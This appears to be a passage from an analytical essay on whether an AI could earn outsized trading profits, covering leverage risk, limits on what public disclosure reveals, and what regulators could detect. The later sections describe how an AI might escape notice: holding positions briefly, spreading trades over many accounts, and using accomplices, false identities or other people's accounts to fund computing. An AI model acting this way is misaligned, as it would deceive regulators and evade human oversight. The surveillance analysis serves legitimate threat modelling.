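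A fund that holds $2 of shares for every dollar of its own capital loses everything if the shares fall by half, even if they later recover. Aschenbrenner's view of AI could still prove correct, but his fund, unlike Citadel, did not have the money to wait. A superhuman forecaster would have the same problem if it borrowed heavily and could not predict when other traders would sell.

Profits are also less concentrated than one might expect. The 20 hedge fund managers with the largest lifetime gains made 21% of all hedge fund profits in 2025 with about 17% of the assets. Most of them turned away new money or returned some to investors that year, which suggests they did not expect to earn the same rate of return on a larger sum. A single AI with a long lead could change this pattern, but it would face the same limits on how much it could invest at high returns.

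### What regulators and rivals could see

Public disclosure would reveal little about an AI's trading. Large investment managers in the United States have to report many of their holdings every quarter. Blarkad's *Jane Street Group, LLC* (2026), an unofficial copy of one of these reports, lists 11,403 holdings on March 31, 2026. Jane Street filed the original on May 12, six weeks later. The report leaves out bets on falling prices made by selling borrowed shares. It also shows only what the firm held at the end of one day, not what it bought and sold during the previous three months, so an AI that held each position for an hour might hardly appear in such a report.

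Firms can also disclose less. Wallstreetcn reports that Jane Street moved debt into private markets, accepting clearly higher borrowing costs so that it could publish less about itself. Investors and journalists have learned much of what they know about its profits from documents it gave to lenders. If a firm with an unusually good AI did the same, outsiders might not even learn how much it was making.

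Exchanges and regulators can see far more because they can get records of individual orders. Researchers used such records in the London study of races between high-speed traders to identify which firms won and lost. Regulators could look for accounts that keep winning in many unrelated markets, or for supposedly independent accounts that make the same trades at the same moment. Unusually high profits would not prove that an AI was acting alone or breaking the law, but investigators could use them to decide which accounts to examine.

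Position limits, which restrict how many contracts one trader can hold, would do more to prevent manipulation than to cap an AI's total profit. If a limit kept profits to $10,000 per market, an AI could still make $100 million from 10,000 markets. It might also trade through accounts in other people's names, so limits work only if exchanges know who controls each account.

Trading profits become harder to hide as they grow. An AI trying to make $100 million a year without attracting attention could spread its trades over 1,000 accounts, each making $100,000. To make $100 billion this way, it would need a million accounts, each with a human accomplice or a false identity. Firms such as Jane Street would also notice that they were losing money on trades that used to be profitable. Surveillance is therefore much more likely to catch an AI trying to become as rich as the largest trading firms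 than one seeking only enough money to rent computers and pay a few people to help it.
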